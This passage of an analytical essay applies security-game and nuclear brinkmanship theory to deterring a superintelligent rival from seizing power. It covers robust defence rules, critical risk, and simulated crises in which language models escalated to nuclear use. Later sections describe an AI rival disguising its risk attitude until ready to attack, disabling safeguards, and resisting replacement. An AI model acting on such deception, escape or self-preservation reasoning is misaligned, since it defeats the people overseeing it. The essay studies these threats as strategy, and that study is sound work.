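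Security agencies have similar trouble with human attackers. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) studies how to place guards when nobody knows how risk-averse the attacker is. It avoids using a prior because agencies can rarely supply one and because a prior is hard to use when there are infinitely many degrees of risk aversion. Yet these agencies know more than the deterrer does. The paper cites an estimate of Al Qaeda's risk aversion based on a decade of its attacks, and the first superintelligence will have no such record. Qian's doctoral thesis, *Handling Attacker's Preference in Security Domains* (2016), contrasts terrorists with poachers. Poachers return often enough for rangers to learn what they want, but terrorist attacks are too rare to learn from, so the defender should look for a plan that holds up in the worst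 case. A bid to seize power is more extreme than terrorism, since the deterrer may not survive the first successful attempt.

High stakes also make the decision depend on probabilities too small to estimate. Suppose a fourth possible rival cares only about total victory, perhaps because its goal requires that nobody else can interfere. It gets a utility of 1 from the whole stock and 0 from any smaller share. Neither a partial share nor the threat of punishment can deter it, so by the deterrence condition only certain failure (q = 1) keeps it from attacking.

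With the earlier costs (0.4q for defence and 1 for a successful challenge), raising q from 0.75 to 1 adds 0.10 to the cost of defence. The extra defence is worthwhile if the probability of a total-victory rival is above 0.4. If a successful challenge costs 100, this threshold falls to 0.004. The deterrer has no evidence that could distinguish a probability of 0.003 from one of 0.005.

### Guarding against the worst case and limiting regret

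Two decision rules don't require probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, the deterrer works out the most it could lose against any possible rival at each level of defence, then picks the level where that loss is smallest.

Under the regret rule, the deterrer's regret is the gap between its loss and the smallest loss it could have had if it had known the rival's type. The deterrer picks the level of defence with the smallest maximum regret. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes ARROW, an algorithm that applies this rule to settings such as wildlife protection, where the defender knows only a range for how much the attacker values each target.

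The table gives the deterrer's average loss against each rival, including the cost of defence, when the rival holds half the stock and would lose everything in defeat.

| Chance that a challenge fails | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Total victory only | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
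| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Under the worst-case rule, the deterrer sets q = 1 and never loses more than 0.40. Under the regret rule, it sets q = 0.75. If the rival then turns out to be risk-averse, the deterrer loses 0.30 where 0.12 would have been enough. That is a regret of 0.18, compared with 0.28 at q = 1. If the rival wants only total victory, the regret at q = 0.75 is 0.15.

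Without the total-victory rival, both rules would choose 0.75. Adding it raises the worst-case rule's spending by a third, whether that rival's probability is one in two or one in a billion. The usual objection to the worst-case rule is that the deterrer's spending depends on the most extreme rival anyone has thought to list.

The regret rule is less sensitive to the list but more sensitive to the stakes. If the loss from a successful challenge is 10 instead of 1, a defence of 0.75 leaves a regret of 2.40 against the total-victory rival, and the rule gives a defence of about 0.97. So the two rules nearly agree when defeat would be catastrophic.

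Both rules can also lead to odd choices when defence becomes steeply more expensive. Suppose, as in the earlier variant, that each halving of the rival's chance of success costs 0.2. Perfect defence is then unaffordable, and the worst-case rule sets defence at 0.71, with a largest loss of 0.647. Raising defence to 0.75 increases the largest loss only to 0.650, but it deters the risk-seeking rival and cuts the loss against that rival from 0.647 to 0.40. The worst-case rule ignores this saving because it counts only the largest loss. The regret rule sets defence at 0.70 to limit overspending against a risk-averse rival, which also leaves the risk-seeking one undeterred. A deterrer should therefore check what a slightly stronger defence would achieve before accepting either answer.

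### Guards and targets

Qian and colleagues applied the worst-case rule to a security game, a model that researchers have used to plan patrols at airports and wildlife parks. A defender has m guards to assign to n targets and chooses the probability that each target is guarded. The attacker observes these probabilities and then attacks one target. Each side's payoff depends on which target the attacker picks and whether it is guarded.

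Most earlier work assumed a risk-neutral attacker. Qian and colleagues use a small example to show that this assumption can make the defender's loss arbitrarily large. The example has two targets and one guard. The attacker loses 1 if caught, gains 1 from a successful attack on the first target, and gains 2 from a successful attack on the second. The defender gains 1 for a catch, loses 1 if an attack on the second target succeeds, and loses far more, say 100, if an attack on the first succeeds.

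Against a risk-neutral attacker, the defender's best plan is to guard the first target with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. Attacking either target then gives the attacker an average payoff of 0.2, and the model assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, which is the second. But a risk-averse attacker prefers the first target, where a smaller gain is more likely, so the defender's average payoff is −59.6 instead of the expected 0.2.

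Splitting the guard evenly between the two targets solves the problem. Both are then equally risky and the second has the larger prize, so any attacker that prefers a larger prize to a smaller one chooses the second, whatever its risk attitude. The defender gets 0 on average, only 0.2 less than it hoped for with the fragile plan.

In larger games, the defender can't find such a plan by inspection. Qian and colleagues allow the attacker any utility curve that rises and never steepens, including the risk-neutral straight line. For a given set of guarding probabilities, the defender's guaranteed payoff is the worst payoff among the targets that would attract an attacker with at least one of these curves. The goal is to choose probabilities that maximize this guarantee.

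Their first formulation was an optimisation program that chose the guarding probabilities and the attacker's utilities together. The program multiplies these two sets of unknowns and needs a yes-or-no variable for whether each target could attract an attack. Such problems can have many solutions that are far from the best but that no small change improves, and the solver got stuck in them. It was also slow, taking about a minute for two targets and 15 minutes for three.

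Their second method, an algorithm called BeRRA, finds the fewest guards needed to guarantee a given payoff. It first guards every target just enough for the defender to get that payoff if the target is attacked. With these guarding probabilities fixed, it can easily check whether any allowed curve would lead an attacker to a particular target. It then reduces the guarding of targets that no allowed attacker would choose, stopping just before one of them becomes attractive. Qian and colleagues prove that the resulting plan uses the fewest guards possible for that payoff. If the defender has enough guards for the plan, the algorithm tries a higher payoff, and otherwise a lower one.

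On three-target games in which the two sides' payoffs were unrelated, BeRRA took under 2 seconds and found plans worth −4.60 on average. The first formulation took about 14 minutes, and its plans were worth −5.69 on average. BeRRA solved games with 50 targets in about two minutes.

### What assuming neutrality costs

Qian and colleagues then compared BeRRA's plans with three others in randomly generated games with 50 targets. The plan for a risk-neutral attacker did worst, behind even a plan that assumed the attacker would always hit whichever target hurt the defender most. A plan that allowed each of the attacker's payoffs to vary separately within a range did better, but not as well as BeRRA's, because it allowed for combinations of payoffs that no single utility curve could produce. The order was the same when the attacker chose at random among the targets that some risk-averse attacker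 might prefer. The charts show large gaps, but the paper gives no exact figures.

The gaps shrink as the two sides' interests become more opposed, and vanish in a zero-sum game, where one side gains whatever the other loses. In such a game, an attacker that departs from risk neutrality accepts a lower average payoff, and the defender gains the difference. A defender that prepares for a risk-neutral attacker has therefore prepared for the worst case.

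This result does not help the deterrer much, because a war between humanity and a superintelligence would probably not be zero-sum. In the running example, a rival that attacks at poor odds hurts itself on average, but it also hurts the deterrer, which would lose nothing in peace.

The security game also differs from deterrence in that the attacker always attacks something, so risk attitude affects only which target it chooses. The deterrer wants to know whether its rival will attack at all.

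Qian's thesis extends the results to risk-seeking attackers and to attackers that follow prospect theory, a psychological account in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. BeRRA needs only a small change to handle risk-seeking attackers, because its proofs require only that utility rises with the payoff. The four plans finished in the same order against both kinds of attacker. Earlier algorithms for prospect-theory attackers, which start from one particular utility curve, did about as badly as the plan for a risk-neutral attacker.

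Qian also found that BeRRA's robust plan did only slightly worse against a risk-neutral attacker than the plan designed for that attacker. The risk-neutral plan, however, did very badly against the worst risk-averse attacker.

In each of these tests, the defender knew the general shape of the attacker's curve and was unsure only of the degree. A deterrer that doesn't know whether its rival avoids or seeks risk would have to allow for both, which would leave more targets open to attack. Robustness would presumably require a greater sacrifice than it did in the tests.

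### Cautious attackers that spread their attacks

*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models a kind of risk that Qian and colleagues left out. Both sides are uncertain about the state of the world as well as about each other, and each may be risk-averse about the state of the world. For example, a poacher does not know where the elephants will be on the day. A risk-averse attacker may then strictly prefer to choose at random among several targets, because a target that is poor in one state of the world may be good in another.

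Sinha built a test game from 1,592 GPS positions of elephants in Lobéké National Park, Cameroon, grouped into ten targets. When each patrol could visit only one target, a risk-neutral poacher put all its effort into a single target. The most risk-averse poacher chose no target with a probability above 0.18 on average. The defender responded by concentrating its patrols where elephants were most common.

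Planning for the poacher's real risk attitude helped the defender most when patrols were limited to one target and the poacher was very risk-averse. When joint patrols could cover up to seven of the ten targets, the gain was close to zero. Broad defences may therefore reduce the deterrer's need to know the rival's risk attitude, though this evidence comes from one small poaching game. Sinha also proves that finding even approximate solutions is NP-hard, so no known method finds them quickly in all large games.

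Sinha's model assumes that both sides' risk attitudes are known and that neither side seeks risk, so it doesn't show how to plan deterrence without that knowledge. It suggests, though, that a cautious superintelligence might divide its effort among chip factories, power grids and data centres. If so, many small intrusions would be only weak evidence that the rival likes risk.

### Small errors and several defenders

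A plan that only just deters a rival is fragile. A defence of 0.75 leaves a risk-seeking rival, whose utility is the square of its share, indifferent between peace and war. If the true exponent is 2.1 instead of 2, deterrence requires a defence of 0.77, so the rival attacks and the deterrer's loss rises from 0.30 to 0.55. Raising the defence to 0.80 increases the deterrer's loss by only 0.02 and stops every rival with an exponent up to about 2.3.

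Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, trace the same fragility in security games to ties. The best plan usually makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker, since otherwise the defender could move guards from an overprotected target to the one under attack. A tiny error about the attacker's preferences then changes which target it chooses. The paper replaces the perfectly rational attacker with one that usually picks the best target or one close to it but sometimes picks another, so that small errors have small effects. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) makes a similar change in a game about deceiving attackers on a network, and reports that the resulting plans held up better when the model of the attacker was wrong.

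Mutzari and colleagues also point out that the worst-case rule fails when several defenders have different interests. The worst attacker for one may suit another, so defenders who each prepare for their own worst case are preparing for different attackers. Governments and AI companies facing the same superintelligence could be in this position. A country with most of the world's chip factories might fear a cautious rival that takes the easiest target, while its neighbour fears one that gambles on the most valuable. The two countries would need to agree on a list of possible rivals before the rule could give them a common plan.

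### When every degree of risk-seeking is possible

The worst-case rule requires only a moderate q if the deterrer can rule out risk-seeking. Half the stock gives every risk-averse or risk-neutral rival a utility of at least 0.5, so q = 0.5 deters them all. But if the rival could be risk-seeking to any degree, the required q approaches 1. The table uses rivals whose utility is their share raised to a power. Its last column assumes that a challenge has a 0.4 chance of success.

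| Power in the rival's utility curve | Lowest q that deters a rival holding half the stock | Smallest share it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 (risk-seeking) | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

With no upper limit on the power, the worst-case rule requires either near-certain defeat of every challenge or an offer of nearly the whole stock. This is not much use, since a deterrer that could guarantee the defeat of any challenge would not need to know the rival's risk attitude. If the square-root rival is the most cautious one possible and there is no limit on risk-seeking, the regret rule still gives an intermediate answer, a defence of about 0.80 with a largest regret of 0.20. The more risk-seeking rivals would still attack, and one attack in five would succeed.

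A measured limit on risk-seeking would still leave the required defence uncertain, because several utility curves can again fit the same measurement. If the deterrer somehow learned that the rival values a fair coin flip for all or nothing at exactly 0.71 of the stock, the convex curves that fit would require a defence of anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. If the rival valued the flip at 0.75 of the stock or more, some of the curves that fit would give almost no utility to half the stock, and the worst-case rule would again require q = 1.

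The deterrer could instead reduce what a victory is worth, for example with the chips described earlier that stop working when taken by force. If a seizure would destroy a fifth of the stock, a rival with a power of 10 still holds back only when challenges fail 99 per cent of the time. But if a seizure would destroy half the stock, the victor ends up with no more than the half it already had. A rival that cares only about its share, and prefers more to less, would then not attack, whatever its risk attitude or odds.

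Like the evenly split guard in Qian and colleagues' example, this works because every risk attitude ranks the options in the same order. It fails against a rival that wants sole control of whatever remains, or one that can disable the mechanism. A false alarm would also destroy half the stock in peacetime, hurting both the deterrer and the rival.

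## Threats that raise a shared risk of disaster

If chips stop working when someone takes them by force, the deterrer has no decision to make once a seizure begins. But most ruinous threats require the deterrer to decide whether to carry them out, and the rival may doubt that it would. For example, if one power grid supplies both the rival's data centres and the deterrer's hospitals, wrecking it to stop a seizure might kill more people than giving in would.

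Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty. In the 1950s and early 1960s, they foresaw that the United States and the Soviet Union would each be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. Powell (2003) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that each could then do its opponent more harm in a war than the opponent could gain from it, but neither could credibly threaten an attack that would lead to its own destruction. It was unclear how either side could put pressure on the other.

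### Leaving something to chance

Schelling argued that a state that would never choose a nuclear war may still choose to run some risk of one. Leaders in a crisis do not fully control events, since a local commander may fire without orders or a crew may misread a radar screen. A state can therefore take a step that makes war somewhat more likely and leave the rest to chance. The opponent faces the same risk and may back down to end it.

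Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, explain the idea in terms of the size of a threat. Although a successful threat never has to be carried out, a careful strategist uses the smallest threat that works, because a threat may fail or someone may carry it out by mistake. If the only threat available is enormous, the strategist can scale it down by threatening only a chance of disaster. This means arranging in advance to lose control over whether the disaster happens while keeping control over how likely it is. In the example of the grid, the deterrer could install an automatic system with a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the grid on each day that a seizure continues.

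Dixit and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as their case. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. Before he announced it, the Soviet leadership had decided not to let the crisis lead to war. Three days after the announcement, it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but it first looked for better terms. The Americans knew none of this. Soviet forces also had tactical nuclear weapons on the island, and Moscow twice drafted and then cancelled orders that would have let its commander there use them against an invasion. Cuban defences fired at low-flying American planes, a missile brought down a U-2 spy plane, and Kennedy's advisers planned an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday. Dixit and colleagues put numbers based on the participants'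 own estimates into a model of the crisis and conclude that it came very close to nuclear war.

Powell warns against reading brinkmanship as recklessness. Leaders may hate raising the risk but do it anyway because they hate backing down more. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading American officials in 1962 thought war could start without either side choosing it, and that they accepted some of this risk and deliberately used it to influence the Soviet Union.

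### Critical risk

A party's critical risk is the highest probability of disaster that it will run rather than back down. Suppose that holding out leads to disaster with probability r and otherwise to victory. Holding out is then worth (1 − r) × u(win) + r × u(disaster). Setting this equal to u(back down) and solving for r gives

critical risk = (u(win) − u(back down)) / (u(win) − u(disaster))

If a rival gets the whole stock by winning, keeps half by backing down and loses everything in a disaster, its critical risk is 0.29 if it is risk-averse, 0.50 if it is risk-neutral and 0.75 if it is risk-seeking. The same chances of failure would deter each rival from a challenge, because a failed challenge and a disaster both leave it with nothing. The rival that cares only about total victory gets no utility from half the stock, so its critical risk is 1 and it never backs down.

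The deterrer has a critical risk too. Suppose it gets 1 if the rival yields, 0.5 if it yields itself, and D in a disaster. Its critical risk is then 0.5 / (1 − D), which is 0.50 if D is 0 but only 0.05 if D is −9. A disaster that killed a large part of the population would put D far below zero, while the rival might lose only its computing capacity. The deterrer may therefore have a much lower critical risk than any rival it is trying to stop.

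Powell names two conditions for brinkmanship to work between states, and a superintelligence might not meet either. First, both sides must consider some outcome worse than giving in. A rival does not meet this condition if it wants only total victory or expects to survive a disaster that destroys the deterrer. Second, each side must be able to raise the risk that events get out of control. A superintelligence might foresee and prevent accidents better than the deterrer can, in which case the risk would depend partly on the superintelligence's own choices.

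### Brinkmanship as an auction

Powell's simplest model treats a crisis as an auction in which the sides bid risk instead of money.

1. The longer the crisis lasts, the higher the probability that it has ended in disaster.
2. Each side decides how high it will let that probability go before it quits. This is its bid.
3. The side with the lower bid quits when the risk reaches that level, unless disaster has struck first.
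4. The side with the higher bid wins, but both sides have run the risk that the lower bid set.

When both sides know which of them has the higher critical risk (Powell calls it resolve), there is no crisis. The side with the lower critical risk gives way at the start, because it can't win and bidding would only expose it to risk. A deterrer with a critical risk of 0.05 would have to give way to any of the three rivals if both sides knew the figures. Crises happen only when each side thinks it may be able to outlast the other.

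Even then, each side accepts much less than its critical risk. In Powell's standard case, each side thinks the other's critical risk is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent. A side whose own critical risk is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It would run a 10 per cent risk if that guaranteed victory, but holding out a little longer only makes the other side somewhat more likely to quit first.

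When the sides' only losses are from disaster itself, Powell's assumptions give this formula for the first side's bid:

bid = 1 − exp(−(t₁ / 3t₂²) × (R₁ / (1 − R₁))^1.5)

Here exp is the exponential function, R₁ is the first side's critical risk, t₁ measures how tough the second side thinks the first is, and t₂ measures how tough the first side thinks the second is. A t₁ or t₂ of 0.48 means a median estimate of 10 per cent for the opponent's critical risk, and 0.96 means a median of about 31 per cent. A side bids more if its own critical risk is higher or if its opponent thinks it is tough, and less if it thinks its opponent is tough.

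In this way, the more resolute side can lose. Suppose side A's critical risk is 10 per cent, but B's median estimate of it is 31 per cent. Side B's critical risk is 30 per cent, but A's median estimate of it is 10 per cent. A holds out until the risk reaches 5.0 per cent, while B quits at 4.8 per cent. If both had known each other's critical risk, A would have given way immediately.

Powell reached similar conclusions earlier with models in which the sides move in turn. In one, the challenger disputes the status quo, and each side can then take up to two steps towards the brink or submit. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), Powell found that the side with the lower resolve sometimes wins, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute opponent. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), he found that greater resolve can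 lower a state's chance of winning. Giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may also not make a challenge less likely, which qualifies the earlier calculation that a better peace always makes the rival easier to deter. One plausible reason is that a challenger with a lot to lose looks especially determined when it challenges anyway, so its opponent is more likely to submit.

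Longer crises allow the sides to learn about each other, but they can reach the wrong conclusions. *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises* (Powell, 2009), a chapter of a book first published in 1990, removes the limit on the number of steps in a crisis. As the crisis goes on, each side generally becomes less likely to escalate and more confident that the other is resolute. If neither side is resolute, both therefore become more mistaken with every step.

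Uncertainty about resolve creates the most risk when the two sides seem evenly matched. If one side is almost certainly weaker, it gives way and the risk is low. Powell (1988) accordingly finds that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. If a deterrer thought its rival was fearless and learns that it is only moderately bold, the deterrer may resist instead of giving way, and the resulting contest carries a risk that surrender would have avoided.

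### One number for stakes and risk attitude

Critical risk combines how much a party cares about winning with how it feels about gambles. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the players who don't give in during brinkmanship are those who fear disaster least or those who most want to win. In Powell's formal model, each side is unsure only about how much the other values winning, not about its risk attitude.

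Within a single crisis, this makes no difference. For each side the crisis can end only in victory, retreat or disaster, so a single number, the critical risk, captures everything about that side's preferences that affects its choices. The critical risk is 0.75 for a risk-seeking rival that would keep half the stock if it backed down, a risk-neutral one that would keep a quarter, and a risk-averse one that would keep a sixteenth. Given the same beliefs, all three hold out equally long.

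The source of the number starts to matter when the outcomes change.

| Rival | Share it keeps by backing down in the first crisis | Critical risk in that crisis | Critical risk if a disaster would leave it a tenth of the stock | Critical risk in a later dispute where backing down leaves it 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.06 | 0.75 | Never backs down | 0.11 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
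| Risk-seeking | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

If the deterrer made the disaster milder, perhaps to protect itself, this would hardly affect the risk-seeking rival, but the risk-averse rival would never back down, because it would prefer even the disaster to doing so. The three rivals also behave differently in the later dispute. A rival that held out because it had little to lose becomes much more cautious once it has a good deal to lose, while a rival that likes gambles stays comparatively bold. So if the unknown is the rival's risk attitude, what the deterrer learns in one crisis remains useful in the next, provided the deterrer can estimate what the rival stood to lose each time.

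Even a minor dispute can distinguish rivals with different risk attitudes if the disaster is large. Suppose the two sides dispute a hundredth of the stock, the rival already holds half, and a disaster would cost it everything. Its critical risk is then 1.0 per cent if it is risk-averse, 2.0 per cent if it is risk-neutral and 3.9 per cent if it is risk-seeking. In a coin flip over the same hundredth, all three would look almost risk-neutral. But to observe the difference, the deterrer has to run a real risk of disaster over something trivial. Even then, a risk-neutral rival that cared twice as much about the prize would look the same as the risk-seeking one.

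### How much risk to threaten

Suppose the deterrer thinks the rival is risk-averse with probability 0.30, risk-neutral with probability 0.50, risk-seeking with probability 0.15, and a type that never backs down with probability 0.05. The deterrer can commit to a level of risk, for instance by setting up the automatic system on the grid. Any type whose critical risk is below that level yields at once. The other types hold out, and if the risk reaches the chosen level without a disaster, the deterrer gives in. As before, the deterrer gets 1 if the rival yields, 0.5 if the deterrer gives in, and D in a disaster.

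| Level of risk the deterrer commits to | Rivals that yield at once | Overall chance of disaster | Deterrer's average result | Better than giving in at the start if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.29 | Risk-averse | 20.5 per cent | 0.55 + 0.205D | −0.2 |
| Just above 0.50 | Risk-averse and risk-neutral | 10 per cent | 0.85 + 0.10D | −3.5 |
| Just above 0.75 | All but the one that never backs down | 3.75 per cent | 0.956 + 0.0375D | −12 |

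The largest of these threats is the safest because so few types would still test it. The smallest is the worst choice, since it carries the highest chance of disaster and deters the fewest rivals. Against the type that never backs down, any threat above 0.75 only adds risk, so the deterrer has no reason to go further. With offers, by contrast, the deterrer accepts a higher chance of war in return for better terms.

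The result depends heavily on the probability that the rival is the type that never backs down. If that probability is 10 per cent, threatening a risk just above 0.75 is better than giving in only if D is above −5.5. At 1 per cent, D must be above about −66. A deterrer that considers the disaster hundreds of times worse than giving up half the stock should not make this threat unless it is almost certain that the rival is not this type.

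The threat also depends on commitment. If the rival does not yield at once, the deterrer knows that it faces the type that never backs down, so continuing is pointless. If D is −9, running the remaining risk is worth about −6.6 on average, while giving in is worth 0.5. A deterrer that is free to stop will therefore stop, and a rival that expects this will not yield. This is why Dixit and colleagues insist that the loss of control be arranged beforehand.

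A threat is dangerous if the rival only partly believes it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the deterrer has committed itself to a risk of 0.75. It then estimates the overall risk at 0.45, which deters the risk-averse type but not the risk-neutral one. If the deterrer has in fact committed itself, the chance of disaster rises from 3.75 to 52.5 per cent, and making the threat is worse than giving in even if D is 0.

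The automatic system may also go off by mistake. If there is a 2 per cent chance of an accident even when the rival yields, the limit on D rises from −12 to about −7.7. A superintelligence may find a way to disable the system, or to set it off when the disaster would hurt the deterrer more than it would hurt the superintelligence.

### Defences can raise the risk

In the earlier cases, better defences always helped the deterrer because they made a challenge more likely to fail. Defences that reduce the damage from a shared disaster instead raise the defended country's critical risk. Powell studied such defences by asking what a national missile defence would do in a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. If the defence stops a fraction e of the damage, a disaster that would have done damage d does only (1 − e) × d.

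For the deterrer with D = −9, the critical risk is 0.05 without such defences. It rises to 0.09 if they prevent half the damage, 0.18 if they prevent 80 per cent, and 0.34 if they prevent 95 per cent. More than half of this rise comes from the improvement from 80 to 95 per cent. Powell likewise finds that missile defences have only modest effects unless they are very good.

A better-protected side pushes harder. Powell's main example is a small state that the United States believes to be very resolute. Without defences, the United States would probably give way, so the risk is low. As its defences improve, it becomes more willing to intervene, and the two sides become more evenly matched. The probability that a nuclear weapon hits the United States therefore rises, even though the defences stop more missiles, and it starts to fall only when the defences are extremely effective. This happens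 even if the United States isn't overconfident in its defences. The United States still does better on average, because it gets its way more often, but a deterrer whose main concern is survival might not accept the added risk.

Using more force puts more pressure on an opponent but also makes disaster more likely. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added the balance of military power, which the standard account of brinkmanship leaves out. His main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the resolute side, so a deterrer that looks determined may limit the size of a challenge it fails to prevent. *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls this tension between pressure and risk the power-risk tradeoff. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional threats only if, among other conditions,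 it has a limited option that can succeed without crossing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Such an option might be cutting off a single data centre instead of a whole country's grid.

### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

Brinkmanship theory was written for human leaders, but there is now some evidence about how AI systems behave in such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

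In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only descriptions of them. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would escalate its action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

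At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. Nuclear threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose one of the eight concession options. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen lower levels of nuclear escalation.

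Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, its median peak on Payne's escalation scale was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward), and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won six of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory in turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

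Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training gave it a preference for restraint that deadline pressure can override. Critical risk offers a simpler explanation, with no change in preferences. In one of the deadline scenarios, the side with more territory at the end won everything. In another, losing meant the end of the regime. If backing down is worth no more than disaster, critical risk is 1 for every type. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the games cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of different stakes.

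The games reveal little about the models' own risk attitudes. The instructions gave one leader a moderate tolerance for risk and the other a high one, and described the second leader's tolerance to the first as "dangerously high". Payne counted GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as having a dangerously high tolerance for risk among the assessments that emerged on their own, but GPT-5.2 was repeating its instructions. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation, including one which stated that success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent finished its preparations. Payne answers the objection that the historical setting steered the models by pointing out that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. This suggests that the models really differ, but doesn't show why.

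The scoring is a further problem because the games contained almost no shared disaster. Territory went to the side that escalated further, although heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces. The rules counted mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, and a side that launched alone could win. An accident, which in Schelling's theory threatens both sides, could help the side that had it. A model could therefore escalate because it had learned how to win the game, whatever its attitude to risk. The rules may also explain why two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 although each found the other's threats highly credible. In Powell's auction, a side gives in sooner when its opponent looks tougher, but in Payne's game a side that held back lost territory.

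With only 21 games, some of the win rates rest on four or six results, and newer models have since replaced all three. To measure critical risk, an experimenter would have to fix what each side gets from victory, retreat and disaster, state the odds of disaster, and raise them until the model backed down. Payne's results do suggest that a rival's record can mislead a deterrer. A superintelligence that has backed down in every ordinary dispute may still refuse to if it expects its developers to replace it next month, because backing down would then leave it with nothing.

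## How a rival can signal or hide its risk attitude

A rival's past restraint can mislead a deterrer even if the rival never meant to deceive. A rival that knows the deterrer is studying its risk attitude can also choose which attitude to display, and its choice depends on how the deterrer will use that information.

Suppose the deterrer bases its offer on its estimate of the rival's risk attitude. As before, a challenge has a 0.4 chance of success, and the least that risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking rivals will accept is 0.16, 0.40 and 0.63 of the stock, respectively. If war is worth 0.3 of the stock to the deterrer, it would rather give up any of these shares than fight. A rival that passes for risk-seeking therefore gets 0.63, which is 0.23 more than a risk-neutral rival would otherwise get and 0.47 more than a risk-averse one would.

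If war is worth 0.4 to the deterrer, it does better to attack a rival it believes is risk-seeking than to concede 0.63 and keep 0.37. A rival therefore does best by appearing risk-neutral, which gets it 0.40 without a war. A risk-averse rival wants to look bolder than it is, and a risk-seeking one wants to look more cautious until it is ready to fight. If the risk-seeking rival's chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while it waits, the war it eventually starts is worth 0.6 to it instead of 0.4.

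The incentives change again when the deterrer uses its estimate of the rival's risk attitude to set its defences. To deter a rival that holds half the stock and seems risk-averse, the deterrer needs challenges to fail only 29 per cent of the time. A risk-seeking rival that passes as risk-averse can therefore attack with a 0.71 chance of success. If the deterrer had known the rival was risk-seeking, neither peace nor war would have been worth more than 0.25 to the rival.

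| How the deterrer uses its estimate | Treatment of a rival that looks risk-averse | Looks risk-neutral | Looks risk-seeking | Attitude that pays best to display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It buys off every type (war worth 0.3) | Gets 0.16 | Gets 0.40 | Gets 0.63 | Risk-seeking |
| It buys off all but the risk-seeking type (war worth 0.4) | Gets 0.16 | Gets 0.40 | War | Risk-neutral |
| It builds just enough defence for the type | Challenges fail 29 per cent of the time | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | Risk-averse |

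A deterrer that announces its policy therefore also tells the rival which type to imitate.

### When words carry information

The easiest way for a rival to signal its risk attitude is to announce it. If the deterrer gave 0.63 to any rival that claimed to be risk-seeking, however, rivals of every type would make the claim, and the deterrer would learn nothing from it.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, showed that costless words can still convey information if the listener can do more than give in or stand firm, the only two choices in most earlier models. In Trager's model, a threatened state can also prepare for war and start one, so an unresolved state that makes a threat may provoke something worse than the status quo. Trager compares this with an airline hiring pilots. The airline can put some trust in what applicants say about their flying hours, because an applicant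 who lies may end up having to fly a plane.

In his historical case, from 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Most theories of signalling imply that this message should have had no effect, since Germany gave up nothing by sending it. But both sides understood that it might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. Germany accepted that risk, and Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

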